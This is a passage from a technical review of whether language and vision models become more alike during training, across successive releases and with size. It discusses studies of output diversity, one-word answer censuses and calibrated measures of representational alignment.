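The similarity of models' outputs also follows different curves during training, depending on the measure. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, to measure how often two runs with different random seeds gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. They suspect that the early peak occurred because all the runs initially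 chose the same wrong answers.

| Measure | Steps 256 to 2,000 | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence between predictions | Runs separate | Larger models slowly reconverge |
| Agreement on answers | Peaks near step 1,000 | Falls, then stays near 0.5 |
| Procrustes alignment, 160 million parameters | Not yet at its peak | Flat or slightly lower after the peak |
| RSA, 160 and 410 million parameters | Rises | Rises |
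| Neuron matching, all but the smallest size | Reaches its peak | Drops, then partly recovers |

Outputs and representations follow different curves even in runs of the same models. Procrustes alignment has not yet peaked when the predictions diverge most sharply. Later, the larger models' predictions slowly become more alike while Procrustes alignment stays flat or declines. This is possible because the measures are sensitive to different things. Two runs may represent sentences in nearly the same arrangement but compute different probabilities for a rare word from it. This can produce a large Kullback–Leibler divergence but may hardly change a correlation across whole sentences.

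Procrustes alignment and RSA give conflicting results for the later training of the 160-million-parameter model, although rotations affect neither measure. The two studies used different sentences and partly different layers, and the measures weight the directions of variation differently, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. Researchers could find out by applying both measures to the same activations.

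Measures that ignore rotations also miss one change late in training. De Varda and colleagues repeated the neuron matching after randomly rotating one run's activations, which preserves all the distances among sentences but mixes the neurons together. If individual neurons had no special role, the rotation wouldn't affect the matching. At step 0, the original neurons matched better than the rotated ones by an average of 0.003, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the gap had grown to 0.014, with most of the increase after step 30,000. The effect is small, but it appeared at all five model sizes, long after the Procrustes peak.

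Later training doesn't have a consistent effect in other kinds of model either. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) examined models that learn to predict how a simulated environment will change. Between about epoch 10 and epoch 50, their mKNN alignment with a fixed reference model rose slightly, fell slightly or levelled off, depending on the model and the environment.

### The choice of starting checkpoint

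A comparison of only two checkpoints can support almost any conclusion about the Pythia runs. These are the results that different start and end points would give for the divergence between predictions:

| Start | End | Models | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Step 256 | All sizes | Convergence |
| Step 0 | Step 128,000 | Smallest | No net change |
| Step 256 | Step 2,000 | All sizes | Divergence |
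| Step 256 | Step 128,000 | Smallest | Divergence |
| Step 2,000 | Step 128,000 | Larger | Slow convergence |

Each row is accurate, but each measures something different. Starting at step 0 shows the net effect of training, but the initial distance depends on how much random noise the untrained predictions contain. At step 256, the runs are alike mainly because they have all learned the same word frequencies. Measuring from there shows that agreement breaking down as the models learn to use context. Step 2,000 is a better starting point for testing whether models that already use context come to use it in the same way.

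The choice of starting point matters just as much for representations. In the deeper layers of the image networks, a study would find strong convergence if it started with untrained models, but little if it started after the first epoch.

Step numbers aren't comparable across training recipes, since batch sizes and learning rates differ. Choosing the starting point by what the models can do is safer, for example by checking when their predictions stop matching plain word frequencies. Checkpoints should also be closer together early in training. With one checkpoint every 10,000 steps, a researcher would miss Pythia's first three phases entirely.

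A shared path through training also doesn't show whether two models converged. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) found that the predictions of image networks with many different architectures and training methods stay on the same low-dimensional surface as the networks learn. But two networks can move along that surface without getting closer to each other.

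## Whether successive model releases are becoming more alike

Unlike checkpoints from one training run, two releases are usually not the same model at different stages. GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.1 share a developer, but they can differ in size, training data and post-training. Comparing release periods therefore means comparing different sets of models, and the average distance between models can fall merely because the mix has changed.

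Suppose there are two kinds of model, heavily post-trained assistants and lightly tuned models. Two assistants are always 0.30 apart, an assistant and a lightly tuned model are 0.40 apart, and two lightly tuned models are 0.45 apart. If assistants make up half of the earlier sample and 90% of the later one, the average distances are about

earlier: 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.39

later: 0.81 × 0.30 + 0.18 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.45 = 0.32

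This fall is real for someone choosing among the models on offer, but it isn't evidence that any developer's models have moved toward another's.

In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared news paragraphs written by two generations of language models. The newer generation used a narrower range of grammatical constructions and especially of word types, while New York Times articles from two similar periods barely differed. But the older models were all base models, which have had no post-training, and the newer ones were all instruction-tuned. The prompts also differed, because a base model continues a text, while an instruction-tuned model needs an explicit request. Gude and colleagues point to instruction tuning as a likely cause, so the result may have little to do with release dates.

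### Three years of creative answers

Researchers at Duke University tested for a trend directly in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* They gave two sets of prompts to 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. One set was the Alternate Uses Task, a standard creativity test, which asked for unusual uses of ten everyday objects. The other was the 100 open-ended requests that Jiang and colleagues used.

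The models came out in 27 different months. The researchers grouped these months in threes, in order, to get nine bins. Within each bin, they compared models from different providers by averaging the cosine distance between their answers to the same prompt. They then fitted a straight line to the distances:

mean distance = α + β × bin number

| Prompts | Earliest bin | Latest bin | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
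| Alternative uses | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| Open-ended requests | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

Over the eight steps from the first bin to the last, the fitted line falls by about 0.11 for alternative uses but by only 0.013 for open-ended requests, where the decline shows mainly in releases from 2025 onward.

Releases were rarer at first, so the early bins cover more calendar time and the slope isn't a rate per year. Those bins also contain few models, and the researchers found the most influential data points there. The slope was negative for both sets of prompts in all 1,000 resampling draws, but resampling can't correct for differences in which providers appear in each bin. A useful check would be to repeat the analysis with only providers that have models of similar size in both early and late bins.

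### Answer length and the encoder's limit

The Duke researchers used one encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and didn't control for length or wording. The encoder's default input limit is 256 tokens, or roughly 150 to 200 English words, according to *Computing Embeddings* in the documentation for Sentence Transformers, the software that runs it. A comparison of long answers may therefore cover only their openings.

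Raising the limit is a poor remedy because the encoder was trained on short texts. In the discussion thread *"max_seq_length": 512 in sentence_bert_config.json*, Aarsen doubled the limit in a search test on longer documents and got slightly worse results. Cutting the texts to 32 tokens gave the best results.

Newer models seem to write more. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the average output of non-reasoning models on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year. But a change in the mix of models can also change the average, since some models write much more than others. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 76 models exceeded the shortest sufficient answer to simple requests, and found that the typical excess differed about tenfold between models.

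Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, offer a closer parallel to creative writing. They gave six mostly newer models the same prompts that six models had answered for a 2024 essay collection. On the topic of health misinformation, the 2026 collection contains about 60% more words, but the growth was uneven. The total rose from about 0.3 million words for GPT-3.5 to about 1.26 million for GPT-5.4 Mini, but only from 0.87 million to 0.95 million between two versions of Claude Haiku.

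Length could matter especially for the alternative uses, because the Duke researchers embedded each model's whole list as one text. As *Pooling and Semantic Shift* found, embeddings crowd together when texts combine many different sentences. Mitra and Kumar's formula for unrelated texts gives a sense of the possible effect if we replace tokens with uses. Let ρ be the energy of what is specific to one use, divided by that of what all uses of the object have in common. Two lists of m uses each, with none shared, then have an expected cosine distance of about

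1 − 1/(1 + ρ/m)

With ρ = 5, the distance is 0.50 for lists of five uses and 0.38 for lists of eight. Longer lists could therefore reduce the distance as much as in the study, even without any shared ideas. Counting the uses in each list would show whether this explanation is plausible.

The effect of length also depends on the encoder. Liu and Shu simulated two groups of comments from a single pool. One group's comments got shorter for two years and then stayed at that length. A standard analysis found a significant break between the groups, at a date when nothing had happened, in 70% of runs with the BGE encoder and 10% with mpnet. Both encoders were trained for sentence similarity but gave different results, so all-MiniLM-L6-v2 needs to be tested separately.

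Wording can also change over time, and a change that models share need not make them more alike. When Rudnicka and Juzek reduced the frequencies of 150 common words to a few dimensions, the main dimension separated the two collections almost perfectly. The only exception was Mistral Nemo, a 2024 model in the 2026 collection. The six models in the older collection spanned 5.5 units on this dimension, and the five newer models on the other side spanned 9.2. The newer models shared a shift in style but were, if anything, more spread out. Claude and OpenAI models diverged even more clearly in their use of contractions such as "don't". Claude Haiku's rate rose from about 2,600 to 30,600 per million words, while the rate for OpenAI's models rose from about 1,100 (GPT-4o) to 1,200 (GPT-5.4 Mini).

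Finally, the Duke researchers collected one answer per prompt, so the distance between single answers could have fallen because each model became more repetitive. Parikh's one-word census, which collected up to eight answers per prompt, suggests this may have happened. The ratio of distinct answers to samples was 33% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-6.1 Sol. It was 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 20% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

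### One-word answers

Parikh first tried embeddings. In a pilot, they made ernie-4.5 look like the clearest outlier in content, but its answers stood out because of their length and formatting. When limited to one-word answers, ernie-4.5 was more conventional than most models, and almost none of its answers were unique to it. Parikh therefore abandoned embeddings and counted exact word matches instead.

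The census covers 105 models and 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree." Parikh scores each answer by its surprisal, which is high when other models rarely give that answer:

surprisal = −log₂ [ (c + 1) / (N + V) ]

Here c is the number of times the other models gave the answer, N is the total number of answers they gave, and V is the number of different answers. If 800 of 832 answers are "oak" and there are ten different answers, "oak" scores 0.07 bits, and a tree that no other model named scores 9.7 bits. A model's overall score is the average over its answers. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft.

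Similarity was high throughout. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that didn't give the most common answer still tended to agree with each other. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. In the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data, the top answer accounted for an average of 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of people's first answers. This comparison is only approximate because the human data came from American undergraduates around 2004, who had listed as many examples as they could.

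The one-word limit doesn't seem to create these favourites. When Parikh removed the limit, "oak" still led about as often. But the models' rankings shifted, with a correlation of 0.58 between the two formats, so a trend in one-word answers might look different in ordinary prose.

### Trends within lineages

To keep new developers from creating a false trend, Parikh compared releases within the lineages of six major providers, 58 models in all. Later releases tended to have lower surprisal (rank correlation with release order −0.27, p = 0.042). But lineages mix tiers, with large flagship models alongside small, fast ones. Gemini's, for example, runs from 2.5 Pro to several Flash models. When Parikh compared releases only within the same tier, the correlation weakened to −0.12 (p = 0.42).

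That average hides large differences between lineages:

| Lineage | Surprisal of selected releases, in bits | Correlation with release order within a tier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.06 (GPT-3.5), 1.24 (GPT-6.1 Sol) | −0.47 |
| Gemini | 2.11 (2.5 Pro), 1.13 (3.6 Flash) | −0.89 (Flash models) |
| Grok | 1.82 (4.20), 1.17 (4.5) | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 1.98 (2.5-72B), 1.20 (largest 3.8) | −0.70 (flagships) |
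| Claude | 2.29 (3 Haiku), 1.00 (Opus 4.5), 1.67 (Opus 5) | +0.40 (flagships) |
| DeepSeek | 1.61 (v3-0324), 3.23 (v3.2), 1.81 (v4-pro) | No steady direction |

GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen became more conventional. Claude did too until Opus 4.5, but several of its fifth-generation models then moved away from the common answers, while others, including Sonnet 5 at 1.19, stayed close to them. Without Claude, the correlation within tiers is −0.40 (p = 0.014), but Parikh decided to leave Claude out only after seeing the results, so this figure is weak evidence of a general trend. The p-value of 0.42 doesn't rule one out, either.

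The score compares each model with the pooled answers of all the others. Since most models in the census are recent, newer ones might seem conventional only because they outnumber the older ones. Parikh checked for this by rescoring the models against pools with equal numbers of models from each of three release eras, and the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.986).

Surprisal also depends on how much a model's answers vary, because more varied sampling produces more rare answers. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 1.62 bits higher than v3-0324, but the gap shrank to 0.55 bits when the temperature was set to zero, which removes most of the random variation. So about two-thirds of the difference came from the spread of their answers. This test can't be run on every model, because 47 of the 105 services ignored the temperature setting, including those for all Claude models and for GPT models from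 GPT-5 on.

Reasoning before answering could also produce a trend. Parikh turned it off in 25 models that allow this, and their average score rose from 1.54 to 2.10. If newer releases are more likely to reason by default, that alone may make their answers look more conventional.

Parikh ran the whole census between July and early October 2026, so the trends concern release order, not repeated measurements over the years. To check for drift, he tested 41 models on 31 prompts at both ends of this period. He measured the change in their pooled answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1 bit. It averaged 0.031 bits, compared with 0.028 between random halves of the same data. The most common answer changed in only two categories, from sapphire to diamond for gemstones and from ant to butterfly for insects. The measurement was therefore stable over the three months, but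 the check used the same models both times, so it doesn't show whether newer releases are more alike.

### Where the common answers come from

A lineage could become more conventional because its developer changes the post-training. Parikh tested this idea on open models with saved stages, scoring each stage against the 105 models of the census:

| Stage | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
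| Base model | 5.88 | 5.82 | 8.69 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 | 3.74 | 5.62 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.75 |
| After reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 3.26 | 5.92 |

Part of the large step at supervised fine-tuning is learning to answer a question, which base models do poorly. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities the models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56 to 68% of the categories, against 17% by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left that figure at 68% but raised the average share of probability on the most common answer from 0.44 to 0.58.

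Fortier and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthens an existing preference more easily than it creates a new one. They trained a base model on about 1,000 examples, including a single metaphor that compared time to a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still used a river in 48% of its responses and did not pick up the sandwich. An implausible metaphor had to appear five to seven times in the training data before the model adopted it.

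"Serendipity" seems to be an exception. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never gave it in 199 attempts at picking a word, but after supervised fine-tuning it was the most common answer, at 14%. Parikh found that a simulated random-word tool in the fine-tuning data returned "serendipity" more often than any other word, which may explain the change.

These results suggest that releases could become more alike without being copied from one another. If base models share preferences and developers fine-tune more heavily, those preferences will show more strongly in each new release. But the evidence comes from open models and may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

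### Agreement about which sentences matter

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, used a task that involves no writing. They asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank the sentences in web documents by importance, and kept the top fifth of each ranking. They compared these selections with 2,523 sets of highlights that readers had made for their own purposes on Glasp, a platform one of the researchers operates.

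Two selections can overlap merely because both favour early or long sentences. Nakayashiki and Watanabe therefore estimated the overlap expected from position and length and subtracted it:

excess agreement = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / number of sentences selected

In a typical document, each reader or model selected 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers had 4.1 selections in common, about 0.6 more than expected, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7, about 2.8 more than expected. As a share of the 14 sentences, the excess was 0.040 for the readers and 0.203 for these two models. The median across all 153 pairs of models was 0.093.

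Part of the gap between models and readers comes from the procedure, which used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights. Selecting at random from the models' choices as well reduced the excess for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 to 0.122, still about three times the readers' level.

Excess agreement was 0.056 between models from 2024 and 0.178 between models from 2026. But five of the six models from 2026 were closed, meaning that their weights aren't public, compared with one of the five from 2024. Three of the 2026 models were also frontier models, while none of the 2024 models was. Nakayashiki and Watanabe say they can't separate the effect of date from the effects of these differences. The models' agreement with readers also rose, from 0.013 to 0.037, but no model agreed with readers clearly more than readers agreed with each other.

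A model's agreement with itself gives a rough ceiling for its agreement with other models. Excess agreement between two answers from the same model was 0.101 for GPT-4o and 0.272 for GPT-5.4. If these two models are typical of their generations, agreement between different models was 0.045 below the ceiling in 2024 and 0.094 below it in 2026. By this rough measure, models have become more consistent with themselves, but agreement between different models is no closer to the ceiling. A proper test would need repeated answers from every model.

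Nakayashiki and Watanabe then tested four OpenAI models released after they had finished their analysis: GPT-5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The new models agreed with the three earlier frontier models at a median of 0.224, and their agreement with readers stayed between 0.029 and 0.042. Agreement with an earlier frontier model varied between 0.187 and 0.234 in no clear order, although the researchers had predicted that it would rise with each release. The comparison holds the developer and tier fixed, but it covers only a few months, so it can't rule out a slower trend.

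### Why the studies differ

All three studies found more similarity among recent models than among the oldest ones. They compared whole answers, single words and selected sentences, so a fault in one encoder can't explain the whole trend. But which models were sampled may explain much of it. The trend weakened in the census when Parikh controlled for tier, and it didn't appear in the short series of OpenAI models. The Duke researchers made no comparable check.

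Another difference between the studies is that the Duke researchers compared models from the same period with each other, whereas Parikh compared each model with a pool from all periods. Claude's recent move away from the common answers is consistent with a falling average distance between models, because Claude comes from only one of the 12 providers in the Duke study.

The size of the decline also depends on the type of task. In the Duke study, it was about eight times as steep for lists of uses as for open-ended requests, though longer lists may account for some of that difference. Length doesn't affect the census results, but the trend was still stronger in categories where one answer dominated. The average score in those categories fell from 1.04 bits for the oldest model in each major lineage to 0.48 for the newest. In the most open categories, it fell only from 2.90 to 2.51.

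## Whether larger and more capable models are more alike

Newer models are usually larger and more capable than older ones, so a trend across releases may be a trend with size or capability. The best-known claim that larger and more capable models are more alike is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality" in their internal representations.

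The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of objects on a wall. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same event. A vision model learns from photographs and a language model from text, but Huh and colleagues expect both to get better at modelling the events behind their data. If so, their representations should become more alike as the models improve.

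### Reasons to expect a trend

Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger and more capable models might be more alike. The first is that every additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a model that can do many tasks. The second is that larger models have more capacity. If there is a best representation, two large models can both come close to it, while two small ones may learn different approximations. Capacity alone isn't enough, because a very large model could also fit the data in its own complicated way. The third reason is that deep networks tend to find simple solutions instead, a bias that Huh and colleagues expect to be stronger in larger models.

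They also work out an idealised case. Suppose a model learns to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under certain conditions, it does best by giving observations a and b vectors whose dot product is

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If rain and umbrellas each have a probability of 10% and occur together with a probability of 4%, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. Suppose one such model is trained on photographs and another on captions. If every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either, the probabilities are the same for both models, so their tables of dot products match apart from the constant.

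Matching dot products imply matching distances, so this argument predicts a CKA of 1, which is much stronger than shared neighbours. But Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires observations that lose no information, and a real caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows. When information is lost, they suggest that alignment may rise only to a cap that depends on how much information the two inputs share.

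### The early evidence

Researchers had connected size with similarity before. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five image-recognition networks from different random starts, with wider networks in some groups than in others. They compared the networks with a measure that finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations are most strongly correlated. To keep width from distorting the comparison, they used a random sample of 128 units from each network's final layer.

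The wider networks ended up more alike. They were also more accurate, and the correlation between accuracy on new images and the distance between networks was −0.96. Because width and accuracy rose together, the experiment can't show which of them made the networks more alike.

Another experiment by Morcos and colleagues supports the idea that a demanding task narrows the choice of representations. They trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, the same ones for each network, so that these networks could only memorise the answers. In the later layers, the memorising networks were less like one another than networks trained on the true labels were, although both kinds fitted their training data almost perfectly. Two memorising networks differed as much as a memorising network and one trained on the true labels. In the early layers, the labels made no difference to how similar the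 networks were.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. They grouped the models by their performance on a standard set of visual tasks and measured the average mKNN within each group. The representations of the most capable models clustered tightly, while those of the weaker models varied much more.

The most striking evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from comparing vision models, which were given images from Wikipedia, with language models, which were given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that agreed more with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

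However, the scores only reached 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours per input, an image and its caption shared fewer than two neighbours on average, though chance would give only about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

### A gradient is not a movement

All of these comparisons are cross-sectional. They compare small and large models after training and find that the more capable the models are, the more alike they are. This can be called convergence with size or capability, but no single model was observed becoming more like another.

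An invented example shows why the distinction matters:

| | Distance before training | Distance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two small models | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Two large models | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After training, the large models are closer together than the small ones (0.50 versus 0.60), but only the small models moved closer during training. This could happen in practice because wide networks with the same architecture already represent the relations among their inputs similarly when their weights are random.

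Usama and Chang found that 14 language models were, on average, less alike after training than with random weights. Their average CKA fell from 0.864 to 0.612. These scores weren't calibrated, and chance CKA can be high with 800 inputs and thousands of neurons. But the overlap between the models' nearest neighbours, which has a chance level below 0.01 here, also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435.

Comparing images with captions avoids much of this problem. Raw pixels and words have little in common, so an untrained vision model and an untrained language model should agree only slightly more than chance. If every pair starts near the same low level, a higher final score means the pair converged more. The Wikipedia caption results are therefore better evidence of convergence than the comparison of 78 vision models, although measuring the untrained models would be safer than assuming where they started.

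A cross-section also can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of other things capable models share. The best models may have more training data in common, or more similar training methods. Huh and colleagues themselves raise the related concern that developers often aim for human-like performance and choose designs that suit the available hardware. Both habits could make models more alike even if the structure of reality played no part.

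The best way to separate these explanations is to follow models of several sizes trained on the same data with the same method. The Pythia runs come closest to this. In those runs, the predictions of mainly the larger models reconverged late in training, which is evidence that reconvergence depends on size. However, the largest of these models has only 410 million parameters, and they all learned from the same text.

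### The trend after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and vision models with their shuffling calibration, to remove the inflation that comes with width and depth. They paired 12 language models from three families with 17 vision models from five, which gives 204 pairs, and used 1,024 captioned images. Like Huh and colleagues, they took the highest score over all layer pairs. They then measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' capability:

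| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in CKA weakened greatly, but the trend in mKNN barely changed, as expected for a measure whose chance level doesn't depend on width.

Gröger and colleagues also asked whether models that agree on an input's neighbours agree on how close those neighbours are. They used a version of CKA that replaces the dot product of two vectors with

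exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This value is 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. With σ = 0.1, it is 0.61 at a distance of 0.1 but practically zero at 0.5, so only very close inputs count. For most pairs of models, the calibrated score at this setting was about zero. With larger values of σ, the models agreed more than expected by chance, but the increase with capability flattened out.

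Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Models with the same distances must also have the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true, so shared neighbours are compatible with both hypotheses.

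The evidence about distances is weaker than the evidence about neighbours. At σ = 0.1, the uncalibrated scores were close to 1, which suggests that hardly any inputs were near enough to each other to count. If so, each model's table has ones on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. Two such tables look alike no matter how one pairs the inputs, so the calibrated score is about zero, possibly because there was nothing to compare.

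The correlation of 0.45 is also uncertain, because the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models and so provide much less information about capability than 204 independent points would. With 12 independent points, a 95% interval around 0.45 would run from about −0.17 to 0.81, which is compatible with either no trend or a strong one. The same rough calculation for mKNN gives 0.51 to 0.95, so its trend is much more certain.

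The result for debiased CKA is the most puzzling. Debiasing already keeps the chance level near zero at any width, so the original trend of 0.65 must come from either the choice of the best layer pair or a real increase in similarity. Shi and colleagues consider global convergence an open question because they object to calibrating a maximum over layers. They also point out that the original hypothesis is about a very strong kind of agreement but relies on neighbour overlap, one of the weakest kinds.

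### Relations and distances

You et al. object to the Aristotelian conclusion for a different reason. CKA and mKNN differ in two ways at once. mKNN is local and considers only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and also depends on how strongly they are related. Either difference could explain why the trend survives under one measure and weakens under the other.

To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. A tree for n inputs has n − 1 links, and the similarity of two models is the share of links that their trees have in common:

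overlap = number of shared links / (n − 1)

Suppose three models place four photographs on a line:

| Model | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus | Links in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 6 | 8 | cat–dog, dog–car, car–bus |
| B | 0 | 2 | 30 | 31 | cat–dog, dog–car, car–bus |
| C | 2 | 0 | 30 | 31 | cat–dog, cat–car, car–bus |

In all three models, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the bus. With k = 1, mKNN is therefore 1 for every pair of models. The trees of A and B are also identical, although the gap between animals and vehicles is 5 in A and 28 in B. The trees of A and C share only two of their three links, because C connects the animals to the vehicles through the cat instead of the dog. The tree shows how separate groups connect, which nearest neighbours can miss.

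You et al. applied this measure to the same kind of comparison, with 204 pairs of vision and language models, and calibrated the scores by shuffling. In every pair, the models' trees overlapped more than they would by chance. Larger models also tended to have more overlap, as they did with mKNN.

They then gave less weight to shared links whose relative lengths differed between the models, and made this penalty increasingly strict. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its alignment with vision models, calculated within each family:

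| Weight of a link with a 10% mismatch | Neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (distances ignored) | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0 (strictest setting) | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The pattern was similar for the size of vision models and for 143 pairs of video and language models. You and colleagues conclude that relations converge locally and globally, while distances converge much less. On this view, Gröger and colleagues were right about distances but wrong to limit the agreement to local neighbourhoods.

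The spanning tree is less global than it sounds, however. It always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing a longer link with that one would shorten the tree. One link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two inputs, so at least half of the links in any tree are local. With 1,024 inputs, that is at least 512 of the 1,023 links. You et al. acknowledge that individual links needn't be long. The rank correlation of 0.968 they found between tree overlap and mKNN may partly reflect these nearest-neighbour links. A better test of global agreement would count only links between inputs that aren't among each other's ten nearest neighbours.

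The strictest penalties are also hard to interpret. Any two noisy representations would fail a test that requires nearly identical distances, perhaps even those from two training runs of the same recipe. As the scores shrink, noise can hide a real trend. The results at the moderate setting are more convincing. With a weight of 0.39 for a 10% mismatch, every pair still scored above chance, but the correlation with language model size had already fallen by about half or more. Applying the same penalty to pairs of vision models would show how much agreement on distances is reasonable to expect.

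### Newer models and better captions

The original language models are now several generations old. Koepke and colleagues tested newer ones and found that alignment with vision models no longer rose with performance on reasoning benchmarks. But *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative.

Both results could be right, because a vague caption limits how well even an excellent language model can match a photograph. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions raised alignment. Koepke and colleagues found the same, but the gain levelled off well before their longest captions.

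Captions can also create a trend with size. Language models differ in how consistently they represent several captions of one scene, and *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that this consistency changes with size within a family. The usual statistical correction for unreliable measurements shows the possible effect. If a measurement has reliability R, meaning that a share R of its variance is signal, then

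observed correlation = true correlation × √R

Suppose a small and a large language model both have a true correlation of 0.40 with a vision model, but their reliabilities are 0.49 and 0.81. The observed correlations are then 0.28 and 0.36, so the large model seems better aligned only because it responds more consistently to different wordings. In two datasets, correcting for reliability changed both how the models ranked and how trends with size were interpreted.

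Whatever the trend with size and capability, Koepke and colleagues and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* both found that models of different modalities remain much less alike than models of the same modality. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models agreed on broad groupings nearly as well as models of the same modality did, but less well on the finer order within a class. They interpret the scores as measuring how well one can translate between two differently organised representations, not progress toward a common one.

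### Agreement on the question but not the answer

Even if larger models represent their inputs more similarly, they may not reason more similarly. Usama and Chang studied this in 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

For each model, a probe (a simple classifier) was trained to predict from the activations whether the model's answer would be correct. After the first layer where this probe beat chance, CKA dropped by more than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs among the 14 main models.

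The models share a little information about whether they will answer correctly, but it has little effect on their answers. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions from the activations changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a broader one.

Pairs of models even had a higher CKA on problems where they gave different answers (0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906). Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which makes their activations less distinctive. They found more diffuse attention on problems that fewer models solved, but this is only a correlation.

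The study is good evidence that high similarity doesn't imply shared success, but weaker evidence about reasoning. All the activations come from the last token of the question, where a model is preparing the first word of its response. Two models might begin with different words and then solve the problem in the same way. If a model works out its answer in writing, most of its reasoning comes after this point. The average CKA of 0.274 after the probe first beats chance is also hard to reconcile with the study's average of 0.917 in deep layers.

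The study also shows no trend with size. When Usama and Chang extended the analysis to two models with about 70 billion parameters, CKA was 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones, almost the same as among the smaller models. They suspect that mathematics reverses this pattern because arithmetic has few correct methods, and predict the same reversal for formal logic.

### What would settle the disagreement

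Huh and colleagues wrote that the next generation of larger and better models might be even more aligned. A fair test would compare new models on inputs that carry nearly the same information in both modalities. If alignment kept rising toward the level found between models of the same modality, that would support the prediction. If it levelled off far below, that would count against the prediction only if the inputs didn't impose the limit. Researchers therefore need to estimate how much alignment the inputs allow before they compare the models. Otherwise, any plateau could be attributed to the inputs.

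Gröger and colleagues say they report whether there is calibrated evidence and do not claim a proof, so a calibrated global score that clearly rises with capability would renew support for the stronger hypothesis. Choosing the layers in advance would answer the objection by Shi and colleagues to calibrating a maximum. If the trend were still missing with enough independent models to detect it, that objection could not explain why.

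For You and colleagues, the main question is whether agreement on distances rises with model size under some other reasonable definition of distance. They tried Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and one approximation of curved geometry, and say that other definitions and other global structures remain to be tested. Usama and Chang would instead need evidence that models agree more in their later layers when they are right, and that removing the information they share changes their answers.

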